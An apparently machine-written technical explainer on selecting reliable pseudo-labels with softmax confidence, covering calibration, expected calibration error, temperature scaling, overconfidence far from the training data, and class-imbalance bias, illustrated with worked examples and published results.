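# Softmax Confidence and Embedding Distance as Ways to Pick Reliable Labels

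## The task of picking reliable machine labels

Softmax confidence and embedding distance are two kinds of score for guessing which of a classifier's labels are right. A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories, or classes, such as spam and not spam for emails, or cat, chicken and dog for photographs. It learns through training, which adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on a set of examples. People usually supply those labels, which is slow and expensive, while unlabelled emails and photographs are plentiful. A common solution is to train a classifier on the few thousand labelled examples the budget allows, run it on a much larger unlabelled pool, and use its outputs as if a person had written them.

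Machine labels are assigned by a model or a rule rather than a person. Some of them are wrong, and a new model trained on them will learn the errors, so somebody has to decide which ones to keep. Keeping them all gives the most training data but often a less accurate model. Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag (2022), in *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, found that training on every machine label was nearly always worse than training on a well-chosen subset. In the best case, discarding labels raised the final model's accuracy by 19 percentage points.

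The same problem appears under several names. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few human labels together with its own guesses for the unlabelled items. Most of the field, including *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2026), calls those guesses pseudo-labels. In weak supervision, an expert writes crude rules, such as "mark a review positive if it contains the word *good*", and a program combines the rules' votes into weak labels. Someone cleaning a mislabelled dataset already has a label for every item and looks for the bad ones at the bottom of the same reliability ranking. When a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, good selection limits how many of the weaker model's mistakes the strong model can copy.

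### From an example to a confidence score

Most of the classifiers discussed here are neural networks. A network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The output of a late layer is the input's embedding. Training tends to give similar inputs similar embeddings, so one can treat an embedding as a point in space and look for other inputs near it.

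The final layer turns the embedding into one raw score for each class, called a logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, with a separate set of weights for each class (and usually an added constant, which this example leaves out). Suppose a photograph has the embedding (2, 1), though real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the weights are (0.3, 0.4) for cat, (0.8, 0.6) for chicken and (0.1, 0.1) for dog, the chicken logit is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2. The same calculation gives 1.0 for cat and 0.3 for dog.

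Logits are awkward to read. They can be negative, and they don't add up to anything in particular. The softmax is a function that converts them into probabilities. For n classes with logits z₁ to zₙ, the probability of class j is

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, an online textbook chapter, works this through for the three logits above. The exponentials are 2.72 for cat, 9.03 for chicken and 1.35 for dog. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The order never changes in this step, so the class with the largest logit always gets the largest probability. Only the gaps between logits matter: adding 100 to all three would leave every probability where it was.

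The classifier labels the photograph "chicken" with a softmax confidence of 0.69, the largest of the three probabilities. Both this confidence and the photograph's position, (2, 1), are evidence about the label. The confidence reflects how strongly the classifier favored chicken over the other classes. A geometric selector uses the position, which allows a different check, such as whether the nearest photographs are also chickens.

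### A ranking and a cutoff

A selector consists of a score that ranks the machine labels and a cutoff that sets how far down the ranking to go. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) uses the same construction for classifiers that may decline to answer. A function scores each input, and the classifier's answer counts only if the score reaches the cutoff. In semi-supervised learning, the usual score is softmax confidence. *CoVar* (2026) describes FixMatch, a widely used training method, as training on an unlabelled example only if its top probability exceeds a preset value.

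Precision is the share of a selector's kept labels that are right (some papers call it purity). Coverage is the share of all the machine labels that the selector keeps. Raising the cutoff normally increases precision and reduces coverage, though it may have no effect over part of the range. *SemiScope* (2026), a system for classification problems in computer security, searches for the best cutoff between 0.5 and 0.99. A cutoff of 0.5 removes no labels, because with two classes the larger probability cannot fall below one half.

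The classifier's accuracy limits how well any selector can do. If a classifier labels 80% of the pool correctly, a perfect selector would rank every correct label above every wrong one, so precision would stay at 100% up to 80% coverage. Beyond that, only wrong labels would remain, and precision at coverage c would fall to 0.8/c, or 89% at 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot measure real selectors by how far they fall below this precision-coverage curve.

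Methods set the cutoff in three ways. Some use a confidence value fixed in advance, as FixMatch does. Others keep the top fraction of the list, as Lang and colleagues do. A third group pays people to label a random sample of the pool and uses the errors on that sample to choose the cutoff. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) analyses a procedure of this third kind, modelled on commercial services such as Amazon's SageMaker Ground Truth. The user states a tolerable error rate. The system trains a classifier on a small batch of human labels, then finds the lowest cutoff at which the measured error on the random sample, plus a safety margin, stays within the tolerance. It labels everything above that cutoff, removes those items from the pool, buys more human labels for the remaining items and repeats the process.

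A poor classifier can still label part of a pool reliably, provided that its score picks out the right part. In one of their tests, the data formed two concentric circles, one per class, and the classifier could only draw straight lines, so even the best line mislabelled half the points. The repeated procedure still labelled almost the whole pool with under 1% error, because each round labelled only the region where the current line worked. Each round also needs a human-checked sample. The sample size that their guarantee requires grows with the inverse square of the tolerated error, so halving the tolerance means checking about four times as many items in each round.

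### What a good precision figure can hide

Precision and coverage are averages over the whole pool, so both can look acceptable even when the selector keeps almost no correct labels for one class. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items has 900 in class A and 100 in class B. A selector keeps 500 labels, of which 475 are right, so precision is 95% and coverage is 50%. But only 5 of the correct labels are for B items. The 25 errors are B items that the classifier labelled A.

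| True class | In the pool | Kept with the right label | Kept with the wrong label | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 470 | 0 | 52% |
| B | 100 | 5 | 25 | 5% |

The last column is recall per class, the share of a class's true members that reach the kept set with the right label. For B it is 5%. Per-class precision would not have exposed this problem, since all 5 of the kept B labels and 95% of the kept A labels are right. The class balance has also shifted badly, from nine A items for every B item in the pool to 99 A labels for every B label in the kept set.

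Plain accuracy can mislead in the same way. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a subtropical city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A program that predicts "no snow" every day is right 99.93% of the time, but its recall on snow is zero.

Real classifiers also show this pattern, because they tend to favour the majority classes, the ones with many training examples. In *CReST*, Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021) trained FixMatch on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The largest class had 100 times as many training examples as the smallest. On a balanced test set, the model correctly recognised 98.5% of the images in the most common class but 8.4% of those in the rarest. When it assigned the rarest label, however, it was right 97.7% of the time. These figures cover all the classifier's predictions, before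 any selection.

Lowering the confidence cutoff to accept more rare-class labels does little for accuracy. In the experiments of *InPL* (2023) on a class-imbalanced CIFAR-10, lowering FixMatch's cutoff to 0.6 raised recall on the three rarest classes, but it let in so many wrong labels overall that the final model's accuracy barely improved or got worse.

### Calibration and ranking quality

A model's confidence can be good in two ways, and a selector may need either or both.

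Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard example, in which 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Perfect calibration means that this agreement holds at every level of confidence, and expected calibration error summarises the departure from it in one number. Ranking quality is how well the score places right labels above wrong ones, whatever its numerical values. The usual measure is AUC ("area under the curve"), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1.0 is a perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

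Two toy models show that good calibration and good ranking can occur separately. Each labels the same 1,000 items and gets 800 right. The first gives every label a confidence of 0.80, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank the labels. The second gives every right label 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98. It is badly calibrated, because the labels at 0.98 are never right, but it ranks every right label above every wrong one. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, use nearly the same two cases and conclude that calibration and ranking are fully independent.

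Now ask each model for its best 500 labels. The first can only offer 500 at random, of which about 400 will be right. The second delivers 500 right labels out of 500. Selection by rank needs ranking quality and has no use for calibration. (It does leave open how many labels to take: ask the second model for its best 900 and 100 of them will be wrong.)

Selection by a fixed cutoff is more demanding. Suppose the rule is to keep every label with a confidence of at least 0.95, hoping for at least 95% precision. The first model yields no labels, and the second yields all 1,000 at 80% precision because its scores overstate its accuracy. A fixed cutoff needs calibration, so that 0.95 corresponds to a real error rate, and ranking quality, so that good labels score above the cutoff and bad ones below it. A human-checked sample can replace calibration. With the second model, a few dozen checked labels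 would show that the cutoff belongs between 0.98 and 0.99. Checking labels would not help with the first model, because its scores don't separate good labels from bad ones.

Kage and colleagues warn that confidence may select badly when a model is poorly calibrated, and they extend this warning to methods that simply sort labels by confidence and take the top few per cent. The warning is slightly misplaced for those methods, because an overconfident model still sorts its labels correctly if it inflates all its scores in step.

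Recalibration is limited for the same reason. Many recalibration methods apply an increasing function to the scores, which preserves their order, so the selector keeps the same labels at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most popular method, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. It can change the order of some examples, but the effect is small. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three image networks, it improved calibration each time but barely changed the distance from the perfect ordering. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the labels, reduced that distance more than any other method they tried.

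*Pearls from Pebbles* (Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the choice of score can matter. The team trained a small network on 4,000 CIFAR-10 images, which left it only 55% accurate, and then used it to label a pool of images automatically, with a target of at most 5% error. With softmax confidence as the score, the system kept 2.9% of the pool, and 10% of those labels were wrong. Temperature scaling raised coverage to 4.9% and the error to 14%. At such low coverage, only a few dozen human-checked images can have scored above the cutoff, which probably explains some of the excess error. But the choice of score mattered more. With the same network and labels, a score trained specifically to separate right labels from wrong ones kept 50% of the pool at 3.4% error. These results come from a single round with one weak network, so the size of the difference may not carry over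 to better classifiers.

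## What softmax confidence measures and how well it matches accuracy

A fixed cutoff such as 0.95 needs a calibrated classifier, and softmax cannot guarantee calibration. It turns even an untrained network's logits into probabilities, so any link between those probabilities and accuracy has to come from training.

In theory, training should make softmax confidence match accuracy. Most classifiers learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, with unlimited data, losses of this kind are lowest when the model is perfectly calibrated. If seven out of ten indistinguishable photographs show chickens, the average loss over the ten is lowest when the network gives "chicken" a probability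 of 0.7. But photographs in real training sets usually differ slightly, and each has one label, so a large network can fit them one by one. The loss is then lowest when the network gives each photograph's label a probability of 1.

### Why training pushes confidence up

The photograph from the earlier example had logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, which gave "chicken" a probability of 0.69. If the photograph does show a chicken, the loss is 0.37. Doubling all three logits leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.90 and cuts the loss to 0.11. Multiplying the original logits by five gives a confidence of 0.997 and a loss of 0.003. The loss never reaches zero, so scaling up the logits always reduces it further.

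Misclassified training examples limit the growth of the logits, because larger logits increase the loss on those examples. But a large network can end up with almost no misclassified training examples, and then very little keeps the logits from growing. The network still makes mistakes on new data, with the same inflated logits.

Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the loss on test images rose, which means the probabilities were getting worse, while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. Deeper and wider networks were worse calibrated, as were networks with less weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights (and so the logits) small. Adding weight decay continued to improve calibration well past the point where accuracy was best.

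Model size only partly explains overconfidence. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved that logistic regression, a two-class classifier with a single layer, is overconfident at every confidence level even when the data come from the kind of model it assumes and the examples far outnumber the weights. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of examples, so doubling the data roughly halves it. The proof covers training without a penalty on the weights, and they expect such a penalty to reduce the problem. They also constructed a different two-class model that is underconfident over part of its range, so overconfidence is not inevitable.

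*Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) also lists scarce data, wrong training labels and class imbalance as causes of miscalibration. Imbalance tends to make a model overconfident in the majority classes.

Some training methods lower confidence instead. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with something lower, for example 0.9 for "chicken" and 0.05 each for "cat" and "dog". The loss is then lowest when the network gives "chicken" a probability of 0.9, and raising the logit for "chicken" further increases it. If the network is right 98% of the time on such examples, its confidence of 0.9 is too low. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) groups label smoothing with mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, and describes both as improving calibration by softening the targets. Whether they improve calibration or make the network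 underconfident depends on how overconfident it would otherwise have been.

### High confidence far from the training data

Softmax compares the classes with one another and does not measure how similar the input is to the training data. The chicken photograph had the embedding (2, 1). An input with the embedding (20, 10) lies in the same direction but ten times as far from the origin, perhaps far from every training example. Logits are weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, so they also grow tenfold, to 10, 22 and 3. The confidence in "chicken" rises from 0.69 to 0.99999, whatever the input shows.

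Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that whole networks behave like this too, if they are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear function inside each. An input that moves away from the origin in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves, and from then on every logit changes at a constant rate. One class's logit grows fastest, its lead widens without limit, and the confidence approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, as long as the linear function in that last region doesn't give two classes the same weights, which they think would hardly ever happen in a normally trained network.

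Rescaling the logits doesn't help, because the top logit's lead still grows without limit after division by a constant. Radial basis function networks avoid the problem by computing each class's score from the distances between the input and stored training points. Far from all of those points, every score shrinks towards zero and the classes become equally probable. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) prevents the overconfidence in ordinary networks by adding an extra class that becomes the most probable as the input moves far from the data.

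The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large, so it doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues could still use the same technique to find high-confidence inputs within that range. How much this matters to a selector depends on the pool. If the unlabelled items come from the same source as the training data, few will lie far from that data. A pool scraped from the web will include items that belong to none of the classes, and the classifier still has to give each of them a label.

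### Measuring the mismatch

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of how far confidence departs from accuracy. Accuracy at a confidence of exactly 0.8317 is impossible to estimate, because hardly any label has that exact value. So the calculation groups labels with similar confidence into bins, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are right, and averages the differences:

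ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of labels, n_b is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all bins. Suppose there are 1,000 labels and ten bins of equal width, seven of which are empty.

| Confidence bin | Labels | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
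| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.042 |

The ECE is 0.067. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy column against the confidence column, and a perfectly calibrated model's points would lie on the diagonal.

The ECE depends on the choice of bins, and wide bins can hide miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel out inside a bin. Suppose the middle bin holds 100 labels with confidence 0.71, of which 80 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.79, of which 50 are right. Together they show a difference of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, but splitting the bin in two gives differences of 0.09 and 0.29 and raises the total ECE to 0.085.

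Narrow bins inflate the measured expected calibration error (ECE) because they contain few labels. A perfectly calibrated model whose labels all have a confidence of 0.9 should have an ECE of zero. With only ten labels per bin, however, some bins will have an accuracy of 0.8 and others 1.0 by chance, and these differences don't cancel because the formula ignores their sign. The measured ECE would be about 0.07, compared with less than 0.01 with 1,000 labels per bin.

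Published ECE values are computed with different bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so most labels from an accurate model fall into the last one or two. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of labels in each. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models, uses ten equal-width bins, warns that the results are sensitive to this choice, and adds a smoothed version without bin edges. A difference of 0.01 between two papers may therefore come only from the binning. ECE also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *V-ECE* (2026) gives an estimator that splits the error into those two parts, and a simpler check is to subtract overall accuracy from average confidence.

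A low ECE does not make a score useful for selection either. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared two confidence signals from Qwen2-VL, which answers questions about images. One was the confidence the model stated in words, and the other came from its internal probabilities. On clean images, their reliability diagrams looked the same. But the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.49, while the internal one had an AUC of 0.92. The stated confidence was almost constant, like that of the earlier toy model that gave every label 0.80.

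### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive constant, the temperature T. Setting T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while setting it below 1 does the opposite. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so the labels and the accuracy don't change.

A simple search finds the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples the network didn't train on. The examples must be new because a network that classifies all of its training data correctly would get the lowest loss on that data from the smallest possible T. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this one number usually worked as well as methods with many more fitted parameters. When they gave each class its own scaling factor, the fitted factors were nearly identical. Their most flexible method, which fits a full matrix, overfitted badly when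 there were a hundred classes or more.

Calibration also depends on the labels used to fit the temperature. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built a small dataset with three groups of points. In the middle group, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so a majority vote always gives the first. Fitting temperature scaling to the majority votes gave T = 0.62, which raised confidence. ECE fell from 0.033 to 0.011 when measured against the majority votes, but rose from 0.063 to 0.096 when measured against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator. Fitting on individual annotations fixes this, and they found that one annotation per example was enough.

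Whether changing the temperature affects which labels a selector keeps depends on the number of classes. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and increases with it. Dividing every gap by the same temperature therefore leaves the ranking of examples by confidence unchanged. *Parametric Scaling Law of Tuning Bias in Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a formal proof of this.

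With three or more classes, the order can change:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, −20) | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 0.909 | 0.691 |

In the first example, one class is 2 points below the top logit and the other is far below it. In the second, both other classes are 3 points below. At T = 1, the second example ranks higher because its top logit has a wider lead over the runner-up. At T = 2, the gaps are smaller, so having two classes close to the top lowers confidence more, and the first example ranks higher. At very low temperatures, the ranking follows the gap between the top logit and the runner-up, which is 2 for the first example and 3 for the second. At very high temperatures, it follows the gap between the top logit and the average of all the logits, which is 8.7 for the first and 2 for the second.

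*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images. Ranked by confidence, the images are in the order A, B, C at temperature T = 1, but B, A, C at T = 0.3 and A, C, B at T = 3. Temperature scaling fits T to improve the probabilities, so any improvement in the order is a by-product. Rabanser and Papernot found that the effect on the order is usually small. They warn against using some other recalibration methods for selection. Histogram binning, for example, replaces every confidence in a bin with one shared value, so if the selection cutoff falls within a bin, the tied labels have to be chosen at random.

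### From overconfident to underconfident image networks

Guo and colleagues contrasted their results with a 2005 finding that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Most of the 19 combinations of network and dataset they tested, covering images and text, had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10. On CIFAR-100, a small five-layer network had an ECE of 0.049, while a more accurate 110-layer network had 0.165. The errors were mostly overconfidence. Bai and colleagues report that another of Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks had an average confidence of 87% and an accuracy of 72%. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it reduced a 152-layer network's ECE from 0.055 to 0.019.

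These results led to a common belief that calibration gets worse as networks get larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Two of the newer families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, were highly accurate and well calibrated. Neither uses convolution, the sliding-filter operation in earlier image networks. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated, but neither size nor the amount of training data explained the differences between families. For one network, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the first stage of training used 300 million images instead of 1.3 million. Longer training made models more accurate but worse calibrated, much as Guo and colleagues had seen within a single training run.

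Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three newer image models (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet. The newer models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for a Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. They suggest that heavy regularisation, data augmentation or very large pretraining sets could be responsible, but they didn't test these causes separately. Training on softened targets would also make a model less confident.

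Underconfidence was useful when the data changed. Blur, noise and other corruptions usually lower a model's accuracy more than its confidence, which widens the gap between the two for an overconfident model and narrows it for an underconfident one. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, the ECE of the three newer models fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

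The same effect explains why recalibration can make calibration worse. Correcting an underconfident model means raising its confidence, and a temperature fitted on clean images also raises confidence on corrupted images, where the increase is no longer justified. For EVA, temperature scaling raised ECE by 0.034 at the most severe level of corruption.

Hekler and colleagues then retrained some of these models on four medical datasets, from 780 breast ultrasound images to more than 100,000 retinal scans. The convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers on all four. On corrupted skin images, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, even for the models that had stayed well calibrated on ImageNet. Temperature scaling worked about as well on the skin images as it had on ImageNet but less well on the other three datasets. They conclude that the ImageNet robustness came from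 extensive training on similar images and not from the design of the networks. People who need machine labels often work with specialist data like this, so the medical results are probably a better guide for them than the ImageNet ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski et al., 2026) kept the weights of 16 image encoders fixed and trained a linear layer on top of each to classify satellite and aerial photographs, a popular way to build a classifier with few labels and little compute. On clean images the classifiers were well calibrated, with an average ECE below 0.04. Simulated cloud at the third of five severity levels lowered the average accuracy from 0.84 to 0.34, and all but one encoder had an ECE above 0.2. Almost all the models had become overconfident. Neither a temperature fitted on 400 clean images nor averaging five classifiers corrected this. Discarding the least confident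 labels did not solve the problem either, because many of the wrong labels had high confidence.

### Zero-shot and language models

Many projects now get their first labels from a general model that was not trained on the task. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, places images and texts in the same embedding space. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a chicken", and the similarities serve as logits. Minderer and colleagues found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a version of CLIP had an average ECE of 0.050 and an accuracy of 57% on four difficult variants of ImageNet.

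Adapting the model can undo this. In the same experiments, test-time prompt tuning, which adjusts the text phrases to the incoming images without labels, raised accuracy to 60% but more than doubled ECE, to 0.121. Temperature scaling brought ECE back down only to 0.067. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that tuning the phrases on labelled examples made CLIP underconfident on the classes it was tuned on and overconfident on new ones. No single temperature can correct both errors, because one group needs higher confidence and the other lower.

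CLIP's good calibration also depends on scaling its similarities before the softmax. The similarities lie between −1 and 1, and CLIP normally multiplies them by a constant of about 100, learned in training. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that without this scaling, the softmax gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes, even when the label is right. Unscaled similarities can't produce a confidence above 0.7% with 1,000 classes or 88% with two, so a cutoff of 0.95 would reject every label.

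For language models, the equivalent of softmax confidence is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests by purpose. Among the models that were right more than half the time, the lowest ECE was 0.066, for one with 62% accuracy. The highest ECE of all 41 was 0.768, for a small, heavily overconfident model whose average confidence must have been above three quarters and its accuracy below one quarter. Training a model to follow instructions made calibration worse in five of the eight pairs compared and better in three. These figures come from 500 requests in a single dataset, so small differences between the models mean little.

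Letting a model reason before it answers tends to make its softmax confidence less well calibrated. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found this for most combinations of model and dataset, and in one case, on visual mathematics problems, ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. A likely reason is that the reasoning largely determines the final answer, so the answer gets a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound. Sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree partly avoids this problem. Of the three measures compared, agreement was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 settings with reasoning on, and softmax confidence was the best calibrated in 13 of 16 with reasoning off.

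*Safety-Flag* (2026), a test of language models as content moderators, illustrates that a selector that only ranks items by confidence needs little calibration. Every model tested made fewer errors when it decided only the half of the items on which it was most confident than when it decided a random half. The benefit was larger when confidence ranked the errors better, but it did not track ECE. Temperature scaling improved calibration but did not change the benefit.

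### What a cutoff of 0.95 means

A fixed cutoff applies directly to the confidence values, so all of the differences above affect it. With two classes, a confidence of 0.95 requires a gap of 2.9 between the logits. With 1,000 classes, it requires a gap of 9.9 between the top logit and the others, if the others are all tied. Temperature scaling with T = 2 doubles both gaps. How easily a network reaches such gaps depends on how long it trained, how strong the weight decay was and whether its training targets were softened.

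The same cutoff therefore selects very different sets of labels depending on the model. With an overconfident network like those of 2017, a cutoff of 0.95 keeps many labels whose chance of being right is well below 95%. With an underconfident one like ConvNeXt, it reduces coverage by discarding labels that are right more than 95% of the time. With a CLIP model tuned on some of the classes in a pool, it can be too strict for those classes and too lenient for the rest. The effect of the cutoff also changes as a network trains. Because the logits keep growing, few labels may pass early in training and most may pass later.

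Temperature scaling makes confidence scores more comparable between models, but only for data like the examples used to fit the temperature. Labeling a random sample of the kept items by hand checks their precision directly. If precision is near 95%, about 450 labels will estimate it to within two percentage points. The check has to be repeated after changing the model, training it for longer or drawing the pool from a different source.

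## Why confidence favours the majority classes

A single cutoff treats every class the same, but a classifier trained on imbalanced data gives its minority labels lower confidence. This is partly because the class mix of the training data raises the logits of the common classes, which would happen even with unlimited data. The other cause is overfitting, which hurts the minority class more but fades as the training set grows.

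### The class mix inside the logit

Suppose a training set has 9,900 majority items and 100 minority items, and some feature appears in 1% of the majority items and 20% of the minority items. The feature is 20 times as common in the minority class, but 99 majority items have it and only 20 minority items do. A well-trained classifier therefore labels items with the feature "majority" with a confidence of 99/119, or about 0.83.

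The same calculation can be done in logits. The minority logit minus the majority logit equals the logarithm of the evidence plus the logarithm of the ratio of minority to majority class size, here ln 20 − ln 99 = 3.0 − 4.6 = −1.6. After the softmax, the minority class gets 0.17 and the majority class 0.83.

If the unlabelled pool has the same 99:1 mix, 0.83 is exactly right. If half of the pool belongs to each class, 95% of the items with this feature are minority items, and the label "majority" is nearly always wrong. The classifier's output is the same in both cases. This table extends the example to other strengths of evidence, with a cutoff of 0.95:

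| Evidence for the minority | Label | Confidence | At a 0.95 cutoff | Chance that the label is right in a 50:50 pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | majority | 0.95 | kept | 17% |
| 20 to 1 | majority | 0.83 | discarded | 5% |
| 500 to 1 | minority | 0.83 | discarded | 99.8% |
| 2,000 to 1 | minority | 0.95 | kept | 99.95% |

A majority label can pass the cutoff with evidence of 5 to 1 against it, while a minority label needs evidence of almost 1,900 to 1 in its favour. In a 99:1 pool, the confidences are correct and the selector reaches its intended precision, but it finds very few minority items. In a pool with a different class mix, the confidences are also wrong.

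Real networks do store the class mix in this way. In *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained FixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 100 times as many images as its smallest. The network's predicted probabilities for a solid-colour image, which contains no evidence for any class, closely matched the class shares in the training data. The match disappeared when they removed the network's bias terms, which are constants that its layers add regardless of the input. They proved only that the prediction for a solid-colour image equals the class probabilities at one particular point in feature space, so the close match with the class shares is an experimental finding.

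### Overfitting hits the minority harder

*A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (Lyu, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) studies the second cause in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each class is a Gaussian (bell-curve) cloud of points in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The minority cloud is centred at μ and the majority cloud at −μ. A linear classifier, like the last layer of a network, learns from n examples and computes one logit for each, positive for the minority class and negative for the majority.

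When n is not much larger than d, a linear boundary can usually separate the training examples without error. Many boundaries can do this, and ordinary training gradually approaches the one with the widest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example).

On new data, the logits of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves overlap, so the classifier makes some errors. On the training data, the logits follow the same curves, except that every value that would have fallen short of the margin sits exactly on it. Overfitting moves these training examples to the margin but doesn't move new examples. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and a minority share of 15%, it moved more than half of the minority class's training logits.

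The effect is worse for the minority because both classes share one limit on the push. After some scaling, the squared push averaged over all training examples cannot exceed d/n, the number of dimensions per example. If the minority makes up 15% of the data, pushing every minority example by one unit adds 0.15 to that average, while pushing every majority example by one unit adds 0.85. The widest margin therefore comes from putting the boundary close to the minority cloud and pushing many minority examples clear of it.

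A shifted boundary causes more minority-class errors on new data. Suppose that with a fair boundary the two bell curves would be centred on +1.5 and −1.5, giving each class an error rate of 6.7%. If the boundary moves so that the centres are at +0.5 and −2.5, the error rate rises to 31% for the minority and falls to 0.6% for the majority. In simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the minority error approached 100% and the majority error approached zero as the minority share shrank towards zero.

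Lyu and colleagues found the same truncated curves in real data: gene activity in blood cells, dog and deer photographs from CIFAR-10, and film reviews. For the photographs and reviews, they trained only a linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained network.

One remedy is to require a wider margin for the minority class. In this model, that only adds a constant to the logit and doesn't change the direction of the weights. The best constant makes the two error rates equal. When the classes are moderately far apart and the imbalance is extreme, this constant can reduce the minority class's error rate from nearly 100% to nearly zero. When the classes are too close together, no constant makes the classifier better than guessing.

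Even the best constant did not restore calibration. In their simulations, the boundary was in the right place each time, but the probabilities became more inflated and calibration steadily worsened as the minority share fell. They proved this trend for the squared difference between confidence and outcome, but showed it for calibration error only in simulations. Their classifier also has weights of fixed total size, unlike a network whose logits keep growing in training, so the amount of miscalibration may not carry over to real networks.

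### What happens to the minority examples

The CReST experiments of 2021 show both effects together in a neural network. The FixMatch model of Wei and colleagues recognised few images of the rarest class, but the rare labels it did assign were nearly always right. Precision on the second-rarest class was similarly high, at 98.3%. Recall on the second-largest class was 99.7%, but precision was lower on the majority classes because the model had assigned them many minority images. Three other semi-supervised methods showed the same pattern.

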